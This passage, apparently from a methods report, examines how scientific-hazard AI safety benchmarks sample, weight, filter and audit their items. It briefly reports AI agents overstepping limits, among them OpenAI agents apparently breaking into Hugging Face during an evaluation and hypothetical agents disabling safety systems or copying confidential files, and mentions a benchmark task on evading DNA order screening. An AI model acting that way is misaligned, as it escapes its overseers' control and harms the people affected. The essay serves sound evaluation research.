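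The four types don't form a proper facet, because the first two describe the user's purpose and the last two describe how harm arises. A malicious user's request for a procedure that is dangerous to carry out would fit both the first type and the fourth. The mapping sentence above avoids this overlap by using one facet for purpose, with three options, and another for the source of harm, with two. Each task then fits only one of the six combinations.

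*SciHazard* uses different sources of categories for different disciplines. For seven disciplines that deal with physical substances, the researchers took 1,548 controlled substances from official lists, including those of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the US select agent rules. They then used language models to identify three technical obstacles to misusing each substance, and combined the substances and obstacles with four stages of misuse, from acquisition to delivery. These stages suit a benchmark on misuse but not one on accidents.

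The other five disciplines are computer science, psychology, sociology, economics and law. For these, language models looked for harmful scenarios in sources such as reports of cyberattacks and studies of past financial crises. Outsiders can therefore check only the substances against an official list.

LabSafety Bench has four main categories and ten subcategories, based on the rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and advice from a university's safety office. Experts took key points from textbooks and from OSHA and World Health Organization documents, used GPT-4o to draft questions about them, and checked the drafts.

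*SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on scientific databases. It divides seven fields into "safety knowledge", where the model should answer correctly, and "safety risk", where it should refuse. Within these it defines tasks such as predicting drug interactions or giving first-aid advice. For parts of medicine and engineering, it takes subdisciplines from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level exam questions.

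*SafeSci* separates knowledge from risk by assuming that a model should answer if the user could find the information on public websites or in public data sets. Anyone can check whether a single fact is public. But *SciHazard* rates some answers as high risk even when every fact in them is public, because combining the facts can be the hard part. The same request could therefore count as safe knowledge in one benchmark and as a hazard in the other.

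The same field name can cover different subject matter in different benchmarks, so two benchmarks can both report a physics score and have hardly any content in common. Physics in *SafeSci* is mostly about radiation and nuclear technology, while in LabSafety Bench it includes high-power lasers and high-voltage equipment. LabSafety Bench covers biology only up to biosafety level 3, because Zhou and colleagues excluded the rare laboratories at level 4, the highest level.

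| Benchmark | Source of the categories | Are research steps a facet? | Are the cells equally full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciSafetyBench | Six fields and four risk types, citing Tang and colleagues | No | Yes, ten research tasks in each |
| *SafeSci* | Databases, literature and an exam taxonomy | No, though some tasks resemble steps | No, from 145 items to 96,852 |
| *SciHazard* | Official lists for substances, incident material for other scenarios | No, it uses stages of misuse | No, most combinations have no question |
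| LabSafety Bench | OSHA rules and a university safety team | No | Equal for the hazard questions about scenarios, with four per scenario |

### How full the cells are

SciSafetyBench divides its 240 research tasks evenly across six fields and four risk types, with ten tasks for each of the 24 combinations. The researchers gave language models the definitions of the four risk types and had them search the literature for risky tasks in a given field. Human experts then checked that the science was correct, that the task was risky and that it had the right label.

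Putting the same number of requests in each cell makes it easier to compare fields. Suppose a model refuses 90% of openly malicious requests and 30% of disguised ones, whatever the field. If physics had 30 open and 10 disguised requests, while biology had 10 open and 30 disguised, the model would refuse 75% in physics and 45% in biology. It would look much worse at biology only because more of the biology requests were disguised. With 20 of each type in both fields, it would refuse 60% in both.

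Although the cells are equal in size, each has too few tasks to give a precise result. If a model handles five of the ten tasks in a cell safely, the 95% confidence interval for that cell runs from about 19% to 81%. Each field has 40 tasks, which narrows the margin to about 15 points either way. SciSafetyBench can therefore give a rough result for chemistry, but very little information about disguised requests in chemistry.

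A grid can also be balanced on the facets it uses but unbalanced on another, such as severity. *SciHazard* sorted the questions of several benchmarks into five levels of severity and put 76% of those from SciSafetyBench at the highest level. It considers many of these scenarios too impractical to be realistic threats. The ratings deserve some caution, because the paper promotes its own benchmark as better balanced and language models assigned most of the severity labels. Still, the field and risk-type labels wouldn't have revealed such an imbalance, since neither describes how bad the harm would be.

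*SafeSci* is at the other extreme. The numbers below are sums of the counts that Zhu, Tian and colleagues publish for each task in the benchmark.

| Field | Safety knowledge | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 96,852 | 14,154 |
| Chemistry | 64,170 | 14,625 |
| Medicine | 37,121 | 6,882 |
| Materials | 23,952 | 4,000 |
| Engineering | 8,979 | 145 |
| Physics | 2,745 | 1,005 |
| Psychology | 2,142 | 1,001 |

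The largest cell has 668 times as many items as the smallest. One biology task, predicting whether a protein is toxic, has 40,000 items, more than there are for all of medical safety knowledge. All 145 engineering risk items are about making weapons, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model refuses other dangerous engineering requests.

These differences mostly follow the amount of data available. A keyword search of the protein database UniProt found 74,657 toxic proteins, and a program can use templates to turn database entries into questions. The team produced more than 90% of its data this way. For physics and psychology, it found few safety data sets and had to work mainly from documents. The number of items in a cell therefore reflects how easily the team could generate questions and does not measure how common or serious the hazard is.

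Biology makes up 40% of the items, so it would dominate a simple average over the benchmark. Zhu, Tian and colleagues report each field separately, so readers can ignore the overall figure. Within biology, though, an average over all the knowledge items would still depend heavily on toxic proteins.

The *SciHazard* grid has far more cells than the benchmark has hazardous questions. Substances alone account for 18,576 cells (1,548 substances × 4 stages × 3 obstacles), while the benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions across all 12 disciplines. Even if every one of those questions concerned a substance and no two shared a cell, they would fill only about 13% of the substance cells.

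*SciHazard* says its combinations ensure systematic coverage of the full chain of misuse. That claim is too strong for individual substances, since most cells have to be empty. It could be true of the four stages if the questions are spread evenly among them.

LabSafety Bench includes at least one multiple-choice question for each key point in its source documents, but sets no quota. A topic with a long manual will therefore tend to get more questions than one with a short fact sheet. By contrast, each of the 404 scenarios has the same four questions about hazards, for a total of 1,616.

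### What each new facet costs

None of these benchmarks classifies tasks by field, research step and type of risk at once. Combining SciSafetyBench's six fields and four risk types with the eight steps above would give 6 × 8 × 4 = 192 cells, so its 240 research tasks would average only 1.25 per cell. If evaluators wrote the tasks without a plan and the tasks fell into cells at random, about 55 cells would be empty.

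Evaluators might then want to distinguish users by skill, as novices, trained scientists or specialists. Adding these three levels would bring the number of cells to 576. Since each task can fill only one cell, their 240 tasks would leave at least 336 cells, or 58%, empty. They would need 5,760 tasks to match SciSafetyBench's current ten per cell.

Splitting a category into smaller ones creates fewer cells in a classification grid than adding a separate facet. SciRisk-Bench (2026) has seven disciplines, 31 subdisciplines and ten risk dimensions. A full grid would have 31 × 10 = 310 cells, not 7 × 31 × 10 = 2,170, because each subdiscipline belongs to only one discipline. But results for subdisciplines may be hard to compare if one discipline has many narrow divisions and another has a few broad ones.

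The obstacles in *SciHazard* are similarly nested. Each substance has its own three, so the third obstacle for one may be unrelated to the third for another. Evaluators can therefore use the obstacles to vary the questions, but they can't report how well models do on "obstacle three" across substances.

If evaluators can't fill every cell of the grid, they can use pairwise testing, a method from software engineering that requires every two categories from different facets to appear together in at least one item. For the 192-cell grid, 48 items are enough, one for each of the 6 × 8 pairs of field and step, if risk types are assigned so that each type also appears with every field and every step. The same 48 items can also cover all the pairs that involve the three skill levels.

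With 240 items, evaluators could write five for each pair of field and step. They could then see whether models do unusually badly at, say, procurement in biology. But they may miss a weakness that appears only when three categories combine, such as when a novice makes a disguised request about procurement. They should also mark combinations that make no sense, so that those empty cells aren't mistaken for gaps in coverage.

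### Hazards that cross fields

Some hazards don't fit in a single cell, however many facets the grid has. For example, a software error in a robotic laboratory can cause a chemical accident, so a task about this hazard belongs to both chemistry and information science. If the evaluators must choose one field, they will probably choose the one they know best. They may also leave the task out because the chemists and the programmers each expect the other group to write it.

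Existing benchmarks have this problem. *SafeSci*'s task on the risks of mixing chemicals is part of engineering, so somebody who looks only at the chemistry results will miss it. Zhou and colleagues assigned each multiple-choice question to a category, but they labeled scenarios by topic and subject because one scenario can involve several categories. This is more accurate than giving each scenario a single category, but makes it harder to count which kinds of hazard the scenarios cover.

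Evaluators could label an item with two fields. Six fields form 15 pairs, so covering every pair would add 15 × 8 × 4 = 480 cells to the existing 192, far too many to fill. Evaluators could more practically ask people who already work across two fields which hazards they worry about, write items for those hazards, and give each item both labels. They can then include the item in each field's results but count it only once in the total.

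### Harm from harmless steps

A sequence of steps can be dangerous even if each step is safe by itself. For example, an agent might run two ordinary reactions correctly but send their waste to the same container, where the wastes react with each other. An item that tests either reaction alone would not detect the danger.

A grid can't list all such sequences of tool use. SciSafetyBench has 30 scientific tools, and if an agent can use any of them at each of three steps, there are 30³ = 27,000 possible sequences. Most are harmless or pointless, but the benchmark has only 120 tool tasks. Writing more tasks for each tool wouldn't have covered the sequences.

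Swaminathan and colleagues report some evidence that sequences matter. They tested a checker that looks at each proposed tool call together with all earlier ones. With one model, adding it to the existing defences raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1% to 89.7%. Passing warnings from one stage of the project to the next, without the checker, raised it only to 79.2%. Some of the checker's gain may not come from sequences, because it also checks whether each request and call is safe on its own. The tasks were chosen to be risky, so the gain doesn't show how common dangerous sequences are in real research.

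One of the nine categories of scientific risk in *SciTrace* is "compositional danger". Monitors can use this category as a reminder to consider sequences, but in a sampling frame it provides no examples for item writers to start from, much like the "all other problems" branch in the car experiment. It is better to work backwards from a harm, as in the fault tree for the overheated reaction, and write an item that includes the whole sequence. Evaluators can label the item with every step it passes through and score the final outcome as well as the individual actions.

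### Acts that nobody requested

Harmful acts that nobody assigned are the hardest to fit into a grid, because the cells describe what the user asks for. If an agent switches off a safety system to finish a harmless assignment, the assignment still falls in the cell for ordinary laboratory work, and the evaluators might check only whether the agent completed it. In a real case that METR reported in August 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before.

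SciSafetyBench's tool tasks detect a narrow kind of unrequested harm. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues represent each tool as a function with settings, such as the temperature of a reactor, and specify which values or combinations are hazardous. When the user asked for nothing unsafe and there was no safety monitor, only 43.3% of the agent's tool calls followed the rules. This is a useful result about accidents, but the test can only detect violations of the rules written for each tool, so it would miss an agent that set the temperature correctly but also copied confidential files.

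To look for such acts, evaluators can give the agent harmless assignments that include opportunities to overstep, as BARC-Bench does with office work. They could pair each of the eight research steps with each of five boundaries: spending, access to data, safety limits, disclosure, and changes to other people's work. They could also vary whether the agent can finish its assignment without crossing the boundary, because an agent that oversteps only when it is stuck may need different safeguards from one that oversteps when a permitted route is available. This gives 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 combinations, so 240 items would allow three assignments for each.

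The five boundaries were written in advance, so an agent may overstep in a way they don't cover. Evaluators should therefore record everything the agent does, including actions unrelated to the assignment, and have someone review the records without a fixed checklist. If the reviewer finds a new kind of overstep, the evaluators can add it as a boundary and write assignments that test it at the other research steps. They also need to give the agent enough freedom to overstep in unexpected ways, which a multiple-choice test can't do.

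## Drawing items from the list and removing some of them

Evaluators have to choose a benchmark's items from a list of tasks or a grid of categories. They then usually remove some because they repeat other items, are too dangerous to publish or take too long to score. Each choice can change which tasks the score represents, even if the list was complete.

### Four ways to choose items

In their review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues distinguish four methods of sampling and report how many benchmarks used each.

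| Method | How evaluators choose items | Used at least in part | Only method used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | They define a space of tasks and pick items from it strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | They take a larger set and keep items that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | They take data sets that are readily available | 39.3% or 27.0% | 12.3% |
| Random | They define a space of tasks and draw items by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

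The review gives two incompatible figures for convenience sampling. Its results section says that 12.3% of benchmarks used only this method and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which makes 39.3%, but its recommendations put the total at 27.0%. The 39.3% figure fits the other numbers better. The last column, which shows the share of benchmarks that used each method alone, adds up to 47.6%. If every benchmark had a recorded method, the other 52.4% must have combined at least two. A total of 27.0% for convenience sampling would leave too little overlap for that, unless about 3.5% of benchmarks had no recorded method.

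These shares cover language-model benchmarks of every kind and may differ for hazardous science, but examples of each method are easy to find in that field. BioTIER is mostly a targeted sample, because Marshall and colleagues wrote prompts for chosen themes and then filled the gaps. The SOSBench team used criterion sampling when it kept only chemicals with the highest rating for both flammability and instability.

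*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for biology, comes close to random sampling. It takes 120 questions from the biology part of WMDP, an older multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. A program computes a number called a hash from each question's identifier and keeps the 120 questions with the smallest hashes. The hashes are unrelated to the questions' content, and anyone can repeat the procedure and get the same questions. This produces a fair sample of WMDP's biology questions, but it is still a convenience sample of risky biology because it starts from questions that somebody else had already written.

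Convenience sampling has the same drawback as borrowing a regulator's list, because the original purpose of the data affects the results. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

With random sampling, every task in the frame has a known chance of selection, so evaluators can calculate how far the sample's score is likely to be from the score on the whole frame. They can't do this with targeted sampling, because nobody knows how likely the experts were to pick a given task. But a random sample can easily miss rare kinds of task. Suppose ten of the 1,000 tasks in a frame could lead to a catastrophe. A random sample of 100 tasks would include none of those ten about 35% of the time.

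### Strata and weights

Stratified sampling solves this problem. Evaluators divide the frame into parts, called strata, and draw items from each one separately. They can take all ten catastrophic tasks and 90 of the others, then correct for the imbalance when they calculate the overall score:

overall score = *W*₁*s*₁ + *W*₂*s*₂ + … + *W*ₖ*s*ₖ

Here *s* is the average score in a stratum, *W* is its weight, and the *k* weights add up to one. The number of items in a stratum affects how precisely evaluators know its score, but it doesn't have to determine the weight.

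Evaluators can weight the strata equally, in proportion to their size in the frame, or by severity, with more weight on strata where a model's help or mistakes would do more harm.

The choice can change a model's overall score a lot. In the published counts of the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, the acquisition and production categories together hold 547 of the 1,361 queries. If a model answers 90% of the queries in these two categories and 30% in the other seven, its overall score is 30% plus 60 percentage points multiplied by the two categories' combined weight.

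| Weighting | Combined weight of acquisition and production | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Every query counts equally | 547 / 1,361 = 40.2% | 54% |
| Every task counts equally | 44 / 117 = 37.6% | 53% |
| Every element counts equally | 9 / 27 = 33.3% | 50% |
| Every category counts equally | 2 / 9 = 22.2% | 43% |
| By severity, if these two categories count three times as much as the others | 6 / 13 = 46.2% | 58% |

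The same answers give an overall result anywhere from 43% to 58%, depending on how the strata are weighted. Weighting strata in proportion to their size makes sense only if size measures something the evaluators care about. Ackerman and colleagues assigned more writers to the tasks where the experts expected AI to help most, so counting every query equally gives those tasks extra weight based on the experts' guesses.

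Equal category weights avoid this, but the score then depends on how the designers divided the categories. If they had split acquisition into two, the schema would have ten categories and the model's score would rise from 43% to 48%, with no change in its answers.

Severity-based weights are closest to what most readers want to know, but they require someone to estimate severity. This is easiest when the strata lead to different harms, such as a skin rash and an explosion, and much harder for the stages of a single attack, because every stage contributes to the same harm. For a benchmark like this one, I would publish the score for each category and let readers apply their own weights.

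Weights also affect precision. If the items in each stratum are a random sample and each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the overall score is the square root of

*W*₁²*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/*n*₂ + …

where *n* is the number of items in the stratum. With one item for each of the schema's queries, the imagined model's score has a standard error of 1.1 points if every query counts equally and 1.5 points if every category does. In the second case, 39% of the squared error comes from attack enhancement, which has only 30 items but as much weight as acquisition. Evaluators who plan to weight categories equally should draw about the same number of items from each. With 151 per category, the standard error would be about 1.2 points.

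### Items that repeat each other

These calculations assume that each item provides new information. If ten items are the same question in different words, a model that gets one right will probably get all ten right, and evaluators will learn little more from the ten results than from one.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If *n* items fall into groups of *m* similar items, and *r* is the correlation between results within a group, then

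effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* uses 141 refusal prompts in 47 matched bundles of three. The effective sample size is 141 if results within a bundle are unrelated, about 70 if their correlation is 0.5, and 47 if the model always treats all three prompts alike. At a refusal rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points for an effective size of 141 and 14 points for 47. The paper keeps each bundle together during both sampling and analysis so that it does not claim the smaller margin without justification.

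Running the same item many times can also make a benchmark seem to cover more than it does. ABC-Bench (Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark), from SecureBio, which also built BioTIER, tests AI agents on three tasks in molecular biology. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) report that each task has up to ten variants, such as different DNA sequences, and that they tested every model ten times, so a model could produce up to 100 answers to one task. The error bars show how much a model's score would vary if somebody repeated the test, but the benchmark still has only three tasks.

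Near-duplicates can also make coverage look better than it is, because a topic with 50 rewordings of one question seems well covered. *XDomainBench* (2026), which tests reasoning that combines several sciences, describes software that compares items by meaning and drops those that are too similar, "to prevent inflated coverage".

Software that removes near-duplicates can delete too much. A question about heating a mixture to 60°C may look nearly identical to one about heating it to 160°C, although only the second is dangerous. The software can also delete rewordings of the same question. Bean and colleagues recommend including some rewordings because language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Evaluators can keep them, average the results within each group of rewordings, and count each group as one item.

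### When one success is enough

Even with good weights and no duplicates, a low average can hide a high risk from repeated requests. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of harmful requests, somebody who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, assuming the results are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Evaluators could report the most dangerous answer instead, but the result depends heavily on the number of items. At the same 1% rate, the chance of at least one dangerous answer would be 26% with 30 items and 95% with 300, so the same model would look worse on the larger benchmark. Reporting how many answers exceed a fixed threshold, and having experts read all of those answers, is usually more informative.

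*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. The researchers tested one openly available model on the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a set of 1,010 prompts based on the schema. Fifteen experts rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and how likely a user would be to accept them. The researchers combined these ratings into a risk score and adjusted it for how often the model refused.

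The average risk score was about 33, well below 55, the lower of two warning thresholds. But 124 answers, or 10.1% of those the experts scored, exceeded that threshold. The researchers gave the model a B+ or an A−, depending on how much risk a developer tolerates, and recommend studying the 124 answers to decide what to fix. I'd trust that review more than the grade, because a B+ is far too high if 20 of those answers together explain how to do one essential task.

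In the pilot, the share of answers above the threshold ranged from 3.4% in operational security to 19.4% in target selection. The overall share was 10.1% whether every answer or every category counted equally. The choice of weights made no difference because the tested model, unlike the imagined one, did not do unusually well or badly in the largest categories.

A weighted average must lie between the lowest and highest stratum scores, which gives readers a quick way to check published results. The pilot's "either" measure counts answers that are dangerous, or that are both accurate and complete. On this measure, at the lower threshold, Ackerman and colleagues report 47.6% for all the answers together but between 75.9% and 94.4% for each category. No weighting of the category scores can produce 47.6%, so the researchers must have made a mistake in one of the tables or used different rules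 for the two.

### From 7,000 candidates to 1,010

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers chose the 1,010 prompts from over 7,000 candidates. The candidates came from people writing prompts online, red-team exercises and existing benchmarks, and all were linked to the schema's tasks. The researchers then removed duplicates, tested whether each prompt could reveal uplift, and checked the general quality of the rest, keeping fewer than 15% of the candidates.

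After duplicates are removed, the benchmark represents the different requests an attacker might make, but not how often each would come up. If 40 people independently write the same question, attackers may be especially likely to ask it too, yet after deduplication it counts only as much as a question one person wrote. Deduplication is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but evaluators can't use the result to estimate what share of real requests would get a dangerous answer.

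The uplift test has a larger effect. The researchers kept a prompt only if ordinary search tools couldn't easily answer it, for at least one of these reasons:

- The information was possibly not on the web.
- The question was too complex for simple searches and needed further analysis.
- Finding all the information would have taken a long time, possibly several hours.
- Traditional search gave an inaccurate answer.

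Suppose 60% of the candidates are easy to look up, and a model answers 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. It scores 73% on all the candidates, but 40% after the uplift test removes the easy ones. Someone comparing the 40% with a score from an unfiltered benchmark might think the model knows less than it does. But 40% is the more relevant number for a claim about uplift, because the easy answers give an attacker little that a search engine wouldn't.

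This test judges prompts one at a time, so the benchmark misses some of the time a model could save an attacker. Fifty questions that each take five minutes to look up would take a person more than four hours, while a model could answer them all in a few minutes. The test would remove all fifty but keep a single question that takes four hours to research. The result also depends on who searches and when. A biologist may find in ten minutes what a beginner never finds, and the web changes, so a prompt that passed in 2025 might not pass now.

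The B3 pilot had no comparison group of people using only the internet. Instead, Ackerman and colleagues reason that every prompt is hard to answer by searching, so an accurate and complete answer must provide some uplift. If a searcher gave up too early when testing some of the prompts, the pilot's results will show uplift where there is none.

Quality control is the least controversial filter, because nobody can score an answer to a question that makes no sense. But beginners often ask muddled questions, and if reviewers correct or delete all of these, the benchmark's prompts will read more like experts' questions. Reviewers can limit this by deleting a muddled prompt only if they can't agree on what its author wanted to know.

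These steps can also shift the balance between categories. Operational security accounts for 7.0% of the schema's queries, but apparently only about 2.4% of the answers the experts scored. The second figure is an inference, because the third paper doesn't give counts by category. Its percentages fit a total of 1,228 scored answers, with 29 in operational security, although the stated total is 942. The 3.4% of operational security answers above the risk threshold would then be a single answer.

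Production's share, by contrast, rose from 19.7% of the queries to about 26% of the scored answers. Filtering is probably only part of the reason. The researchers combined two runs of the benchmark that named different bacteria, and counted a prompt twice if its bacterium differed between runs. Production prompts were more likely to count twice because a prompt about growing bacteria usually names one, while a prompt about avoiding the police may not. The scores also exclude prompts that the model refused to answer.

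Nobody intended to cut operational security to a third of its former weight. Evaluators can catch such shifts by counting the items in each stratum after every filter and recording why they removed each item. *RepBench* (2026), for example, groups existing data sets by the capability they measure. Software flagged 64 of the links between data sets and capabilities as doubtful, and human reviewers removed 25 because the data sets didn't measure the linked capability. The release lists all 64, so anyone who later changes the categories can look up which decisions to reconsider.

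### Tasks that a program can score

Some tasks never become items because scoring the answers would take too much work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* gives three reasons for choosing the tasks in ABC-Bench: they are technically challenging, programs can score them objectively, and together they illustrate what AI agents can do. The agent has to design DNA fragments for assembly, redesign fragments to evade DNA order screening, and write code for a liquid-handling robot.

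Liu and colleagues prefer tests that run without human graders because evaluators can repeat them on many models. Their second choice is to have another model grade the answers, if someone has checked that it grades reliably. They use human graders only if neither works.

This preference excludes much of the task universe. The paper lists six kinds of capability that matter for biosecurity, and the three tasks cover two of them: writing code to manipulate sequences and operating laboratory robots. The other four include purchasing materials and analysing data. The paper also outlines a longer pathway in which one step depends on persuading a scientist. It is harder for a program to check whether an email would have convinced that scientist than whether DNA fragments fit together.

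The tasks that remain probably make models look better than a broader set would. Liu and colleagues say the benchmark's main limitation is that agents can largely complete the tasks by writing code, which current models do very well. The human experts averaged only 20–33% on the three tasks, partly because they had to program. For the two fragment tasks, a biologist would normally use design software or work by hand. All the models with scores beat the median expert, but this is much better evidence of how well they do biology tasks by writing code than of how well they do biology in general.

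Developers who use the benchmark may narrow it further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the two fragment tasks, which test how well the model designs DNA but not whether it can run the equipment to assemble it.

B3's prompts, by contrast, call for long, open-ended answers that a program can't mark. In the pilot, each of the 15 experts received roughly 200 to 400 answers to rate on five scales, or about 3,000 to 6,000 assessments in total for one model. A developer could hardly repeat this for every new version.

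Evaluators can combine the two approaches if they weight each group's score by its share of the frame. Suppose programs can score 30% of the tasks in a frame and experts must score the rest. A benchmark has 100 items from the first group and 20 from the second, and a model gets 85% on the first and 45% on the second. The plain average over the 120 items is 78%, but the weighted average is 57%. Twenty items give only a rough estimate of the second group's score, but without them the result would be 85%, a more precise figure that covers only 30% of the tasks.

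### Secrecy and refusals

Evaluators also remove items for security reasons, and what the score covers depends on whether they remove them from the benchmark or only from the published paper. Liu and colleagues publish the prompts for the fragment design and robot tasks but withhold the one for evading DNA screening. They still test models on it, so the score covers the task, but outsiders can't check how good the prompt is.

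If evaluators delete items that are too dangerous to handle, the set of tasks the benchmark samples from will be incomplete, and the missing tasks will be concentrated among the most harmful. It is better to keep such items and restrict who sees them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for instance, participants agreed not to share the questions outside the study.

A model can also remove items by refusing to answer them. Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of the accuracy scores. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on fragment design, but it refused 58% of the attempts, so the score covers only the other 42%. The test doesn't show where its true score falls between 42%, if it would have failed every attempt it refused, and 100%, if it would have passed them all.

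Refusals were most common on evading DNA screening, the task most relevant to misuse. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused it every time, and Claude Opus 4 refused it 90% of the time. Only four of the eight models have a published score for it, so the benchmark provides the least information about this task. Liu and colleagues write that every model they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but for this one the claim can rest on only those four models.

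Evaluators should count a refusal as a safe result if their claim is about what the public can get from the system. If the claim is about what the model is capable of, a refusal is missing data, and they should report the range of possible results or test a version of the model without safeguards.

### Proxy tasks

Instead of deleting a dangerous task, evaluators can replace it with a proxy task, a safer one that they expect to give similar results. Nathaniel Li and others released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark in 2024. According to Ackerman and colleagues, it has 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity.

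A benchmark of this kind replaces dangerous knowledge with related but safer knowledge, and replaces carrying out a task with picking the right answer from several. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes earlier evidence that the results may not carry over to real tasks. GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly, but in studies with human participants a range of models gave no significant uplift over the internet alone. Those studies date from 2024 and tested much weaker models than today's, and small studies can easily miss a real effect. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a WMDP score as a measure of how close a model brings someone to building a weapon.

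Proxies also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the evaluations of eight AI developers and found that the publicly described benchmarks had all rapidly saturated, meaning that models scored so high that the tests could barely distinguish them. Epoch AI considers the implications for biological risk uncertain. Once nearly every model answers nearly every proxy question correctly, the proxy can no longer show differences in difficulty among the real tasks, which may still be large.

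Another common substitution is to ask about a harmless microbe instead of one that has been used as a weapon. The third B3 paper argues against this. There is less public information about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory bacterium, but there may be much more about the pathogen's history as a weapon. Because a model learns from both kinds of text, it could do better or worse on questions about the real pathogen than its answers about the harmless one suggest.

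I think this argument is right, but the pilot doesn't test it. Ackerman and colleagues report results by category and by the reason for keeping a prompt, not by bacterium, so readers can't see whether the model did better on prompts about the most dangerous bacteria. The researchers had already run the prompts with different bacteria, so they could have compared the answers.

They defend using real pathogens on the grounds that B3 has no answer key, which lowers the danger if the prompts leak. That is true of the prompts, but once a model has answered them and experts have marked which answers are accurate and complete, the evaluators have something close to an answer key and have to protect it. They withheld the model's name for a similar reason, because it rarely refused.

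*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is more accepting of proxies. Its sample text for developers says that a virology benchmark doesn't specifically include pathogens that have been used as weapons, "but we think it is still informative". Developers should support such a statement with evidence, for example by testing several models on both the proxy and a few real tasks in a secure setting. If two models score 60% and 80% on the proxy, and 40% and 60% on the real tasks, the proxy at least ranks them correctly and shows the size of the difference. If both score 50% on the real tasks, the proxy is measuring something other than the ability to do those tasks.

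ABC-Bench includes a small comparison of this sort. Most tests of the robot task use a simulator, but the researchers also had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a real robot that assembled harmless DNA. All three attempts succeeded, a better result than in the simulator, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be as low as 29%. The conditions also differed, because in the laboratory a person passed error messages back to the model until its code ran, while in the simulator the model had to check its own work and didn't always do so thoroughly. The simulator may have underestimated the model only because nobody reported the errors to it.

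## Checking and reporting coverage

Even a well-planned benchmark can lose whole groups of tasks when evaluators filter the items. Anyone who can read the finished items can look for these gaps with a coverage audit. The auditor chooses a reference classification, assigns each item to one or more classes, and counts the items in each class to find those with few or none.

Designers can run this check on their own benchmark, as Marshall and colleagues did with BioTIER. But designers' classifications will usually omit whatever they overlooked, so an audit is more informative if it uses someone else's classification.

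Sorting mistakes can make a benchmark appear to cover a research step that it omits. Suppose an auditor sorts 500 items about laboratory work into the eight research steps described earlier, and none of the items is about procurement. If the auditor chooses the wrong step for 5% of the items, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other steps, procurement will appear to have three or four items. The auditor can catch these mistakes by rereading every item in the steps with the fewest items.

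A correct count can mislead too. Forty questions about filling in order forms would make procurement look well covered without testing whether an agent buys things it shouldn't. The audit also couldn't show that the benchmark has no items about waste disposal, because waste disposal isn't one of the eight steps.

### Six public benchmarks and the EU's list

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) audited 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks against the list in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The list has 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). The largest benchmarks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

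The researchers used a language model to label the questions. To choose the model, they had experts label a stratified random sample of 597 questions, then compared three models' labels with the experts'. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts most closely. The experts agreed with 78% of the capability labels it gave, and it gave 76% of the capability labels that the experts had given. Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

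These are some of the results for capabilities:

| Capability | Questions | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | MMLU, 6,649 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | BIG-Bench Hard, 574 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | BBQ, 245 |
| Using tools | 191 | Humanity's Last Exam, 179 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | MMLU, 16 |
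| Evading human oversight | 0 | None |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 | None |
| AI research and development | 0 | None |

The zeros are probably more reliable than the small counts. If Gemini finds 76% of the questions in every class and its misses are independent, the chance that it would miss all ten questions in a class that has ten is less than one in a million. But the 76% is an average over all capabilities, and the paper gives no separate figure for rare ones. A sample of 597 would most likely contain none of the 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Auditors could test an empty class by adding a dozen questions that clearly belong there and checking whether the labeller finds them.

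A small count can consist almost entirely of errors. Controlling physical systems is the capability closest to running a robotic laboratory, but 245 of the 277 questions labelled as testing it come from a benchmark about social stereotypes. A labeller that wrongly applied this label to one question in 700 would produce the same count.

A bigger oddity is that Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts, as testing a propensity to use capabilities harmfully. The breakdown by benchmark shows none in the other five. Prandi and colleagues conclude that this benchmark is the only one to test the tendency meaningfully. A labelling error seems more likely, especially since Gemini also put exactly 1,852 of the exam's questions under hallucination. The validation sample included only 30 questions from this benchmark, so such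 an error would barely affect the overall accuracy.

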